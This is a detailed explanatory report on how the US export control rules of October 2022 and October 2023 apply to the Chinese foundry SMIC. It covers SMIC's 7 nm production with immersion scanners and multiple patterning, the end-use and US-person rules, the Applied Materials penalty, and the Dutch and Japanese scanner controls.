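# SMIC and the US Semiconductor Export Control Rules of October 2022 and October 2023

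## SMIC's advanced fabs and the limits on them before October 2022

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker and makes the country's most advanced logic chips, the kind used in phones, servers and AI systems. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted what American companies and citizens could supply to China's advanced chip factories, or fabs. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, the same year Japan and the Netherlands began to restrict their own exports of chipmaking machines. SMIC was a main target, but it had already started making the class of chips that BIS wanted to keep it from making before October 2022, under earlier, looser limits.

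Companies such as Huawei, Nvidia and AMD design chips but hire contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make them. SMIC is a foundry, as is the much larger Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). SMIC took in $9.3 billion in 2025, according to its *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026), and could process more than a million wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are built up) a month, counting each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 of the older 8-inch size. It ranks second in the world by 2025 sales among companies that do only foundry work, according to its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). The research projects SMIC lists there are for 28 nm and older chips, with none at 7 nm. Most of what outsiders know about its advanced production comes from industry sources and from people who take its chips apart.

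Those figures in nanometres (nm) name generations of technology, called process nodes. A smaller number means denser chips, though it no longer matches any dimension on the chip.

SMIC does its advanced work at SMIC South (Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation), a subsidiary in Shanghai. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the subsidiary's two fabs. SN1 makes 14 nm chips, and SN2 makes 7 nm chips and houses SMIC's research on advanced nodes. The threshold BIS later set, 16/14 nm or below, covers both fabs. SMIC announced the two projects in 2017, and SN1 went from 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 to a claimed capacity of 15,000 at the end of 2020, with a target of 35,000.

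SMIC presents its other large fabs, in Beijing, Tianjin, Shenzhen and the Lingang district of Shanghai, as plants for 28 nm and older chips. But Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee that evidence pointed to work "well below the 28nm threshold" at the newer Beijing, Lingang and Tianjin sites. His written testimony (McGuire 2025, in *Protecting the Foundation*) does not give that evidence. The dispute matters because the same machines can often make chips on either side of that threshold.

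### The tools and their makers

A fab builds a chip in layers, and most layers go through a similar cycle. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine, or scanner, projects the layer's pattern onto it. A chemical developer then washes away part of the coating, and an etch tool cuts into the film through the openings. Cleaning tools remove the residue, and inspection and measurement tools check for defects and for errors in the size and position of each feature.

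Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for this equipment. ASML, of the Netherlands, has about 83% of the lithography market; the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon compete with it mainly in older machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make deposition and etch tools. Tokyo Electron also makes the machines that coat and develop wafers. KLA, another American company, specialises in inspection and measurement. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that China's toolmakers together could produce less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm fab needs.

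A fab still depends on the toolmaker after buying a machine, because parts wear out, settings drift, and the maker's engineers and software keep the tool within its tolerances. McGuire judged that Chinese fabs probably could not keep operating their ASML scanners without ASML's servicing. SMIC similarly warns its shareholders that the world has few qualified suppliers of certain core equipment, parts and service support, and that a shortage could harm production. A government can therefore limit a fab by blocking new machines or by withholding the parts and service that keep installed ones working.

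### How an immersion scanner can make a 7 nm chip

The finest patterns need a scanner that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and SMIC has never received one from ASML, the only supplier. It works instead with immersion scanners, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water. A standard formula gives the finest pattern of lines that such a machine can print in one exposure:

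smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the same point on the next, and half-pitch is half of that. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. In air it cannot exceed 1; the water raises it to 1.35. The factor k depends on the illumination, the mask and the light-sensitive coating, and for a single exposure of regular lines it cannot fall below 0.25. At that floor:

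0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm

The finest possible pitch is therefore about 71.5 nm. In practice, fabs work at a k closer to 0.28, which gives a pitch of about 80 nm.

In TSMC's 7 nm process, the tightest metal wires have a pitch of 40 nm, the transistor gates about 57 nm, and the fins (upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in each transistor) about 30 nm. An immersion scanner cannot print any of the three in one exposure. An EUV scanner, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a numerical aperture of 0.33, has a theoretical minimum half-pitch of 10.2 nm and can print the 40 nm wires in one exposure. But TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018 without EUV, using multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser steps.

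The simplest form of double patterning splits a layer's lines between two masks, with every other line on each. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, recoats the wafer, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Two patterns with an 80 nm pitch combine into one with a 40 nm pitch.

For the most regular layers, fabs prefer a method that needs only one exposure to form the lines. To make fins at a 30 nm pitch, it runs as follows:

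1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 120 nm, comfortably within its range, and an etch tool transfers them into a sacrificial layer.
2. A deposition tool covers the tops and sides of these lines with a film of even thickness.
3. An etch tool that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops and from the floor between the lines. A thin wall remains on each side of every line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines and leaves the walls. There are now two walls for each printed line, at a pitch of 60 nm. This is double patterning.
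5. The fab etches the pattern of the walls into a second sacrificial layer and repeats steps 2 to 4 on it. That leaves four walls for each printed line, at a pitch of 30 nm, which is quadruple patterning.
6. The scanner returns, often more than once, to print the cuts that remove whatever stretches of line the design does not need.

These methods require a small overlay, which is the error in aligning one printed pattern with another. In the 40 nm-pitch wires, where wires and gaps are each 20 nm wide, a second exposure that lands 5 nm to one side makes the gaps alternate between 15 nm and 25 nm. A somewhat larger error brings neighbouring wires close enough to short. In the wall method, the thickness of the film sets the spacing, so misalignment doesn't affect it, but the cuts must still be aligned. A cut that should end midway between two fins 30 nm apart will reach the centre of the wrong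 fin if it lands 15 nm off, and much smaller errors will damage that fin. Errors also accumulate. If two patterns each miss the same reference layer by a typical 3 nm, independently, they typically miss each other by 3 × √2, or 4.2 nm.

A misplaced pattern can ruin every chip in the affected part of the wafer, and each extra step adds another chance of ruining chips. If thirty extra steps each spoiled 1% of the chips, the yield, meaning the share of chips that survive, would be about 74% (0.99 to the thirtieth power). CSIS reported that industry sources put SMIC's 7 nm yield at roughly 50% in 2023, compared with 76% for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017, which also used no EUV. At the same cost per wafer, a working chip costs about one and a half times as much at 50% yield as at 76%.

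The extra steps also take up machine time. A scanner that exposes 240 wafers an hour can finish a single-exposure layer on 240 wafers in that hour, but only 80 if the layer needs three exposures, one for lines and two for cuts. The fab must then buy more scanners or accept lower output, and it also needs more deposition, etch and inspection capacity. For reasons like these, Jason Abt of TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips by taking them apart, expected SMIC's 7 nm capacity to be very limited (Abt, in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*).

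### The EUV block and the 2020 Entity listing

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV scanner to a Chinese customer that Nikkei and others identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020) describes how the sale failed. Washington could have claimed jurisdiction if American components had made up more than 25% of the scanner's value, but a Commerce Department audit reportedly found that they did not. US officials therefore tried persuasion. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, who then received an intelligence report on the matter at the White House in July 2019. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

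By ASML's account, the block has held. In June 2026, after a news report that the US commerce secretary feared an EUV machine had reached China, ASML said it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

On 18 December 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten affiliates, including SMIC South, to the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), BIS cited China's policy of military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military-industrial organisations of concern. The licence requirement covered everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on export licensing.

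BIS adopted a presumption of denial for license applications covering items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology. It would decide applications for all other items case by case.

Few machines met that description. Nearly all the equipment that makes chips at 10 nm and below can also make them at 14 nm and above, and an exporter could truthfully say so in its license application. Industry sources told CSIS that fabs sometimes reuse more than 90% of their tools between these nodes. CSIS concluded that the listing definitively blocked almost nothing except EUV equipment, for which American companies are not the main suppliers. Some American toolmakers did not need to apply for a license because they built their machines in Singapore or Malaysia, so the machines did not count as US-origin. Dutch and Japanese suppliers could also keep selling most of their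 equipment.

BIS approved a great deal. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it granted suppliers to SMIC 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion, by a Reuters count that CSIS cites. That sum should not be mistaken for sales. It is more than seven times SMIC's entire revenue for 2021, which was $5.4 billion, and a licence only permits a shipment. A longer record comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), which obtained data from the toolmakers for its report of October 2025. Its Finding 7 gives the results of two companies' applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates:

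| Result | One toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Another toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

Where BIS reached a decision, it approved 83% of one company's applications and 89% of the other's. The committee did not learn which items the licences covered but thought they were "very likely not" for advanced equipment. If most tools can serve both older and newer nodes, however, even less advanced equipment could have been used at the newer ones. On the other hand, the figures run well past October 2022 and do not separate SMIC South from the older fabs. Industry sources told CSIS that BIS typically denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced facilities after August 2021, so the looser treatment of those sites may have lasted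 only about eight months.

### The chip of July 2022

By August 2021 SMIC probably had what it needed to make 7 nm chips. It had offered 14 nm production since 2019, and most of the same equipment could also be used for 7 nm. In July 2022 TechInsights examined a bitcoin-mining chip from the Chinese company MinerVa Semiconductor and reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have made it with 7 nm technology. Further work confirmed the finding and found many similarities to TSMC's 7 nm process.

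TechInsights published that second result under the title *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, which overstates the finding. An examination of this kind shows structures, materials and dimensions, but Abt acknowledged that it cannot identify the machines used to make the chip. SMIC lacked EUV, but according to CSIS, no 7 nm fab anywhere runs without controlled American technology.

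The chip was also relatively easy to make for a 7 nm chip, because a mining chip doesn't need the dense blocks of memory that a phone processor does. TechInsights wrote only that the technology might lead to "a true 7nm process". The discovery also didn't reveal the yield, which would normally decide whether such production made commercial sense, but the Taipei Times pointed out that month that Beijing might be willing to subsidise SMIC's losses. The same newspaper noted that MinerVa's website gave July 2021 as the start of mass production. If that date is correct, SMIC had been making 7 nm chips for about fifteen months when BIS issued its rules in October 2022.

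## The rules on advanced fabs and on US persons

Under SMIC's 2020 listing, BIS's licensing decisions depended mainly on the item being shipped, but under the rule BIS issued on 7 October 2022, they depend on the building that will receive it. Section 744.23 of the EAR is an end-use rule, so it requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item is too ordinary to need one otherwise. A second rule, § 744.6, restricts what Americans may do for the same buildings when the goods fall outside US jurisdiction.

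The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release of that day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, gave separate thresholds for logic and memory chips. A year later, BIS (2023) revised both rules and gathered the thresholds into a definition of "advanced-node" chips. A logic chip meets this definition if it has non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs, or is made with a process at 16/14 nm or below. SMIC's 28 nm lines fall outside the definition.

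### What a supplier must find out

A supplier first checks whether its product is subject to the EAR. Anything in the United States is, and so is anything of US origin, wherever it is now. A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25% for China (the de minimis rule). It is also subject if it falls under a foreign direct product rule, which covers certain items made abroad with US technology or equipment. The end-use rule applies however simple the product is, so tubing for an advanced fab needs a licence just as an etch tool does.

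The supplier must then consider what the destination building makes. If it knows the building makes advanced-node chips, it needs a licence, even for a tool meant for an older production line there. If it knows the building makes only older chips, the end-use rule does not apply. A supplier that does not know still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the US control list, but not for other items such as tubing. BIS defended this last provision by arguing that it would affect Chinese companies that are open about their capabilities less than those that are not. A signed assurance from the buyer helps but is not conclusive, and a supplier that deliberately avoids finding out breaks the rules.

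BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so the applicant has to make a case for approval. Since the 2023 revision, two exceptions have carried a presumption of approval instead. One is for fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or an allied country, which excludes SMIC. The other is for items that have a foreign-made equivalent outside US jurisdiction. On its face, that exception could help an American company whose etch tool competes with one from Tokyo Electron, even if the buyer is SMIC South. But in a letter to BIS, McCaul (2024), then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote that SMIC South faced a presumption of denial and did not mention the exception.

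Suppose that an American toolmaker receives several orders for the same ordinary etch tool, of a type that generally needs no licence for China. The answer varies with the destination:

| Destination | End-use rule | Entity List | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC South | Licence needed | Licence needed | Presumption of denial |
| 28 nm fab of another listed SMIC company | No licence needed | Licence needed | Case-by-case review |
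| 28 nm fab of an unlisted company | No licence needed | No licence needed | Free to ship |
| Fab of an unlisted company, node unknown | Licence needed | No licence needed | Presumption of denial |

The two 28 nm rows assume that the toolmaker knows the building makes no advanced-node chips.

SMIC South already needed a licence for all such items, so the end-use rule changed only the likely outcome of an application. If CSIS's sources were right about the refusals since August 2021, the rule mostly wrote an existing practice into the regulations.

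American supplies were still reaching SMIC South a year after the October 2022 rule, apparently with permission. In February 2024 the South China Morning Post and The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had sent dozens of letters to SMIC's American suppliers late in 2023, suspending permission to sell to the plant. The letters followed Huawei's release of the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a chip from SMIC South. Many companies had already stopped selling to the plant, but one of Reuters' sources said the letters halted millions of dollars' worth of materials and parts from at least one, Entegris. Reuters found no evidence that Entegris had broken the law.

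BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter, without a new regulation, and has continued to do so. In 2026 it sent letters ordering toolmakers to stop some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among the recipients, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*.

### Why the rule applies to buildings

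The end-use rule applies to a "facility", which BIS explained in 2023 means a building. One site may have several production lines at different nodes, and BIS wanted to restrict the advanced ones while interfering as little as possible with other trade. Applying the rule to the whole company would have kept American tools out of SMIC's 28 nm fabs, while applying it to individual production lines would have let a tool into an advanced fab if the buyer promised to use it only on an older line.

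The 2023 revision also replaced "fabrication" with "production", because some companies had read the earlier term as covering only the clean room. The rule still does not cover buildings where engineers develop chips but do not produce them.

Several companies asked BIS to publish a list of the restricted fabs. They argued that a list would save them much research, and that without one, two exporters could investigate the same Chinese fab and reach different conclusions. BIS replied that it also preferred to use the Entity List where it could, and that it would add companies as it identified them. But no such list would be complete, so exporters would still have to make their own inquiries. The end-use rule has an advantage over a list because it applies as soon as a fab begins advanced production, whether or not BIS has noticed.

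That advantage depends on suppliers knowing what happens inside a fab. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, claimed that a "wafer bridge" with an automated overhead track can carry wafers between two of SMIC's fabs. They say one fab is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic chips, while the other officially runs only older processes and can import tools that the first cannot. They argued that the two are effectively one fab.

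If advanced wafers cross the bridge, the rule as written probably already covers both buildings. The EAR defines "production" to include all stages of manufacture, so a building that etches one layer of a 7 nm chip and sends the wafer back is taking part in advanced-node production. But a toolmaker may not know that the wafers cross, and BIS may not be able to prove it. Patel and colleagues inferred the sharing from the layout, but the layout shows only that sharing would be easy, not that it happens.

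McCaul repeated the claim to BIS a week later, but he cited SemiAnalysis for it, so his letter is not independent confirmation. He described the legal position more carefully. BIS might refuse a tool for SMIC South and then license the same tool for the building next door, but SMIC could not import whatever it liked for that second building. McCaul also called SMIC South's progress at 7 nm "a smoking gun" for violations of US law. That goes too far, because SMIC was making 7 nm chips before October 2022 and could have kept using machines it had bought lawfully.

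Patel and colleagues pointed out a simpler route that needs no bridge, in which a supplier delivers a tool to a warehouse and the buyer later moves it into any fab. When a member of the public raised a similar worry, BIS answered that moving a tool within China can itself require a licence, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site who help operate their equipment. McCaul thought Chinese restrictions on checks left American companies and BIS with essentially no way to verify where tools ended up. He asked BIS to inspect every SMIC facility, and to pause all of the company's licences if China did not agree to a full audit.

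### SMIC companies that are not on the Entity List

The Entity List applies only to the companies and addresses on it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not added some of SMIC's subsidiaries and affiliates. Its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) records that Applied Materials kept shipping products to unlisted SMIC affiliates after the December 2020 listing. A 28 nm fab run by an unlisted affiliate falls in the third row of the table, and an ordinary American etch tool can go there without a licence. If the affiliate's building makes advanced-node chips, the end-use rule applies in full. McGuire claims that SMIC's newer sites operate at nodes well below 28 nm, but the rule would cover them only if they had reached 16/14 nm or used non-planar transistors.

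BIS closed this gap for about six weeks in 2025. Its Affiliates Rule, effective 29 September, extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) recounts that BIS suspended the rule for a year in November, following a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, an unlisted SMIC subsidiary therefore does not inherit its parent's restrictions.

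SMIC companies on the Entity List can also try to buy equipment through other firms. In September 2025, BIS added two Chinese firms, GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, to the list for acquiring American equipment for two of SMIC's listed Beijing subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *Firms accused of aiding SMIC in acquiring US semiconductor tools* (2025).

### What Americans may do for an advanced fab

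The end-use rule does not cover an etch tool that Tokyo Electron builds in Japan with little American content. The US-person rule, § 744.6, can still apply to a US person who helps deliver or repair it. A US person is a US citizen or permanent resident, a US company, or anyone in the United States. The rule took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS announced it.

A US person needs a licence to ship or transfer foreign items to an advanced Chinese fab, to facilitate their shipment, or to service them there. Since 2023, servicing has expressly included installation. As with the end-use rule, the person must know that the item will be used in a building that produces advanced-node chips. If the node is unknown, the requirement covers only the chipmaking categories of the control list. Certain advanced tools need a licence for any Chinese fab, but US persons may service them without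 one at fabs that make only older chips.

BIS explained that facilitating a shipment means making it easier by helping to bring it about. A manager who decides to send a restricted machine to SMIC South facilitates the shipment, but a clerk who processes the invoice or a lawyer who advises on the rules does not. Executives cannot avoid liability by arranging not to hear about such deals, because BIS will consider what they should have known.

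The rule on US persons rests on an older power to control support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS created the licence requirement by notifying US persons that these activities "could involve" support for such weapons. One company commented that no allied government had given its own citizens a similar notice.

American toolmakers withdrew staff from advanced Chinese fabs within days of the October 2022 rules, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Some companies stopped more work than the rules required, and BIS later said it regretted any pause in work that its rules did not restrict.

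The 2023 revision took effect on 17 November and removed much of the pressure on allied companies. It exempted individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake in it. BIS did not want the rule to discourage allied firms from hiring Americans, and it expected allied governments to control the work themselves where necessary.

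The Netherlands and Japan are on the list of allies, so an American engineer employed by ASML or Tokyo Electron could again service a machine at SMIC South without a US licence, as Dutch and Japanese colleagues had always been able to do. Spare parts, software and technology still needed a licence if they were subject to the EAR. The exemption covers only individuals, so Lam Research, which is a US person because it is a US company, remains bound by the rule.

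The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore largely determined whether ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing SMIC's advanced fabs. A year after the exemption was announced, Patel and colleagues wrote that the Netherlands and Japan had broadly matched the American restrictions on particular types of tool, but had not adopted the Entity List or the end-use controls. BIS had given up a means of stopping this servicing before the two allies had adopted an equivalent.

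The change did not exempt Americans employed by SMIC itself. A US citizen there who approves the delivery of a foreign machine to SMIC South, or repairs one, still needs a licence. The provision does not forbid Americans to work for SMIC, and it does not apply to those whose jobs involve no shipping, facilitating or servicing. A freelancer who works for both ASML and SMIC is exempt only for the ASML work.

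### AI chips made inside China

In October 2022, BIS also issued companion rules that restrict the sale of high-performance AI chips to China. They also apply to foundries in China through a foreign direct product rule. Such a chip is likely to be subject to the EAR if it was designed with certain American software or made on equipment derived from American technology, even when the designer, fab and customer are all Chinese.

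That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that a Chinese designer therefore probably needs a US licence to send its design files to the fab, and the fab probably needs another to send the finished chips back. BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D involved violations of this kind, and warned that anyone in the world who uses them without authorisation risks penalties. It made an exception for those who obtain a chip only to analyse it. The guidance does not mention SMIC, but Patel and colleagues name it as the maker of the 910B.

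BIS has little practical power over a delivery from a Shanghai fab to Huawei, so the warning mainly affects companies outside China that might buy or use the chips. Another BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and kept the worldwide scope of this foreign direct product rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Tools built outside the United States

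The end-use rule, like the Entity List, left an opening for tools that American companies built abroad. Applied Materials had tried to use that opening before the October 2022 rules existed. In Gloucester, Massachusetts, it made ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. On 25 September 2020, BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to send such equipment to SMIC. Applied Materials was already planning to finish some of its implanters in South Korea, and the next day a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on the plan.

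Under this "dual-build" process, the Gloucester plant partly built each machine's main modules after SMIC placed an order, then shipped them with all the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea. Workers there completed and tested the modules and sent them on to SMIC. According to the BIS order, the company did this without a licence for 54 machines between March 2021 and June 2022, and attempted it for two more, in November 2020 and July 2022. The equipment was worth about $126 million in all. SMIC South was among the SMIC companies that received implanters.

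Applied Materials relied on a customs-law test under which a product can gain a new origin if enough work is done on it in a second country. According to the law firm Fenwick, BIS rejected the test because it does not appear in the EAR, but did not set out a clear test of its own. Supply Chain Dive reported that the company admitted the conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) announced the settlement on 11 February 2026. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, and the second-highest BIS had ever imposed.

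The ruling leaves room for tools that are made abroad from the start. In the same order, BIS accepted that the outer enclosures of these implanters, which Applied Materials produced in Asia and shipped from Singapore, were not subject to the EAR. Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that Lam Research could not export a certain advanced etch chamber to China from its American factories, but could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia, even to a customer on the Entity List, if no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

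On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted this route with a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. The rule applied the EAR to certain tools built abroad with American technology and bound for China, and to a wider range of such tools bound for Chinese chipmakers that BIS had specially marked on the Entity List. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which left the Dutch and Japanese governments to regulate what ASML and Tokyo Electron shipped from home. Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea were not exempt, so the rule constrained American toolmakers' Asian factories.

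## Which immersion scanners SMIC could buy

SMIC's 7 nm process depends on immersion scanners, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left out of 3B090, the new category of tools it restricted in October 2022. A tool in 3B090 needed a licence for any Chinese buyer, whatever the buyer's fab made. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes eleven types of equipment in the category, all of them deposition tools, such as machines that plate wafers with cobalt or fill narrow contact holes with tungsten. Scanners that use 193 nm light stayed in an older category, 3B991, whose items can generally go to China without a licence, except to a restricted fab or buyer.

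Listing the scanners would have achieved little by itself. Only the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon sold them, and a scanner built abroad was normally outside the EAR unless its US content exceeded 25%. To keep immersion scanners from SMIC, the United States needed either action by the Dutch and Japanese governments or a new basis for jurisdiction over their companies' machines. In 2023, both governments took some action, and the United States extended its jurisdiction to some of the machines.

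Governments usually agree on such lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on goods with military uses. Several companies told BIS that it should have sought agreement there first. BIS answered that the matter was too urgent, but it expected the group to adopt the controls eventually. Partly for that reason, BIS abolished 3B090 in its October 2023 revision and moved most of its contents to 3B001, a long-standing category. BIS dropped one type of deposition tool after a company pointed out that 65 nm fabs had used it for more than a decade. It added certain etch, annealing and cleaning tools, and immersion scanners.

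### The Japanese and Dutch controls

Japan had already added "ArF-wet lithography equipment" to its control list on 23 July 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its October 2023 rule. ArF stands for the argon fluoride laser that produces 193 nm light, and "wet" refers to the film of water. The Japanese control applies to all regions, not just China, so from that date Nikon needed the Japanese government's permission to send SMIC such a machine.

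The Netherlands followed in September 2023, requiring a licence to export ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models. The "i" marks an immersion machine, and a higher number generally means a newer and more precise one. XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a reprinted Reuters article, reports that ASML had warned its Chinese customers not to expect these machines from 2024 onwards.

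ASML could still deliver some of them in the last months of 2023 because it held Dutch licences. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reported that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence for shipping the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023. ASML said this affected a small number of customers in China, which it did not name.

Neither Dutch step touched two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the middle of ASML's range. The United States restricted those itself.

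### The American tests for resolution and overlay

The American entry for immersion scanners, 3B001.f.1.b, took effect on 17 November 2023. It covers scanners with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer that meet two conditions, one on resolution and one on overlay, and does not list specific models.

The first condition is a resolution of 45 nm or less. BIS calculates resolution with the half-pitch formula given earlier (k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture) and fixes k at 0.25, which ASML describes as the physical limit. An immersion scanner therefore comes out at 35.7 nm, as before. The best imaginable scanner that works in air comes out higher:

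0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.00 = 48.3 nm

The 45 nm limit separates the two kinds of machine. The constant k depends partly on the customer's masks and coatings, so if it were not fixed, a seller could argue that its scanner performs worse in practice. At a k of 0.35, the immersion scanner would be rated at 50 nm and the entry would not cover it.

The second condition concerns the overlay error between two patterns printed by the same scanner. The entry has two bands, one for a maximum error of 1.50 nm or less and one for a maximum error above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The entry does not cover immersion scanners with a larger error.

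If two exposures each miss the same reference layer by the full limit, in opposite directions, they land 3.0 nm apart on a machine at the 1.50 nm limit and 4.8 nm apart on one at the 2.40 nm limit. In TSMC's 7 nm process, where the tightest wires and gaps are each 20 nm wide, the first machine would leave gaps alternating between 17 nm and 23 nm, and the second between 15.2 nm and 24.8 nm. The less precise machine makes the process harder and probably lowers the yield, but it does not rule out 7 nm production.

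ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) places the 1970i and 1980i under a US provision that covers only the second band. The 2000i and its more precise successors belong in the first band.

| ASML model | Overlay band | Licence needed from | Licensing government |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2100i | Up to 1.50 nm | September 2023 | Netherlands |
| NXT:2050i | Up to 1.50 nm | September 2023 | Netherlands |
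| NXT:2000i | Up to 1.50 nm | September 2023 | Netherlands |
| NXT:1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | 17 November 2023, for advanced-node logic only; 7 September 2024, for any Chinese fab | United States, then Netherlands |
| NXT:1970i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | 17 November 2023, for advanced-node logic only; 7 September 2024, for any Chinese fab | United States, then Netherlands |

### The 0% de minimis rule

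BIS made the 1970i and 1980i subject to the EAR by removing the 25% threshold for machines in the second band, not by putting them on the American list. Under this 0% de minimis rule, a foreign-made scanner is subject to the EAR if it contains any controlled US content and two further conditions hold.

One condition of the rule is that the buyer will use the scanner to develop or produce advanced-node logic chips. A factory that makes only memory chips is outside the rule, however advanced its memory. After talks with the US government, ASML reported that the restriction affected these scanners only at a limited number of advanced facilities. ASML did not name the facilities, but SMIC South was an obvious candidate because it was China's leading producer of advanced logic chips.

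The other condition is that the country from which the scanner was first exported does not control it. BIS said it did not need to add a US control where an equivalent one existed. Japan had controlled immersion scanners since July 2023, so Nikon's machines were exempt from the start. The Netherlands controlled only the 2000i and later models, so the rule applied to ASML's 1970i and 1980i.

Members of the Dutch parliament asked what the arrangement meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to deal with two licensing systems at once. On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government published its own licence requirement for the two models, effective the next day, and ASML began applying for licences to The Hague instead of Washington. In late 2025 the footnote in the US regulation, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, still named only Japan, but a country's exemption depends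 on having the control, not on being named there.

Dutch trade minister Reinette Klever justified the change on security grounds, saying that technological developments had made exports of these machines riskier, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*. ASML called it a "technical change" that would not affect its financial outlook, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands expands chip equipment controls ASML expects no impact* (2024).

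The Dutch requirement was wider on paper than the American one it replaced. The United States had required a licence only for machines used in advanced logic production, while the Netherlands required one whatever the machine's use, so the Dutch government could also refuse a sale to a 28 nm fab. ASML's forecast suggests that the company did not expect many such refusals.

### One scanner, two SMIC fabs

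Suppose that SMIC orders two NXT:1980i scanners, one for SMIC South and one for a fab that makes nothing more advanced than 28 nm chips. US parts account for less than 25% of each machine's value, and ASML knows what each fab makes. Its obligations depend on when it ships:

| Shipping date | To SMIC South | To the 28 nm fab |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | No licence for the machine, but US persons need one to help ship or service it | No licence |
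| December 2023 | US licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence |
| October 2024 | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |

In November 2022, the scanner for SMIC South was not subject to the EAR, so neither the end-use rule nor the Entity List restrictions on SMIC applied to it. ASML could ship it if its American staff took no part in the transaction.

A year later the 0% rule brings the same machine under the EAR, and it needs a US licence under the control list, the end-use rule and the Entity List. ASML could ask BIS to consider a contract signed before 18 October 2023, but that would not guarantee approval. The scanner for the 28 nm fab remains outside the EAR because its buyer will not use it for advanced-node logic. The Entity List therefore does not block it, even if the fab belongs to a listed SMIC company.

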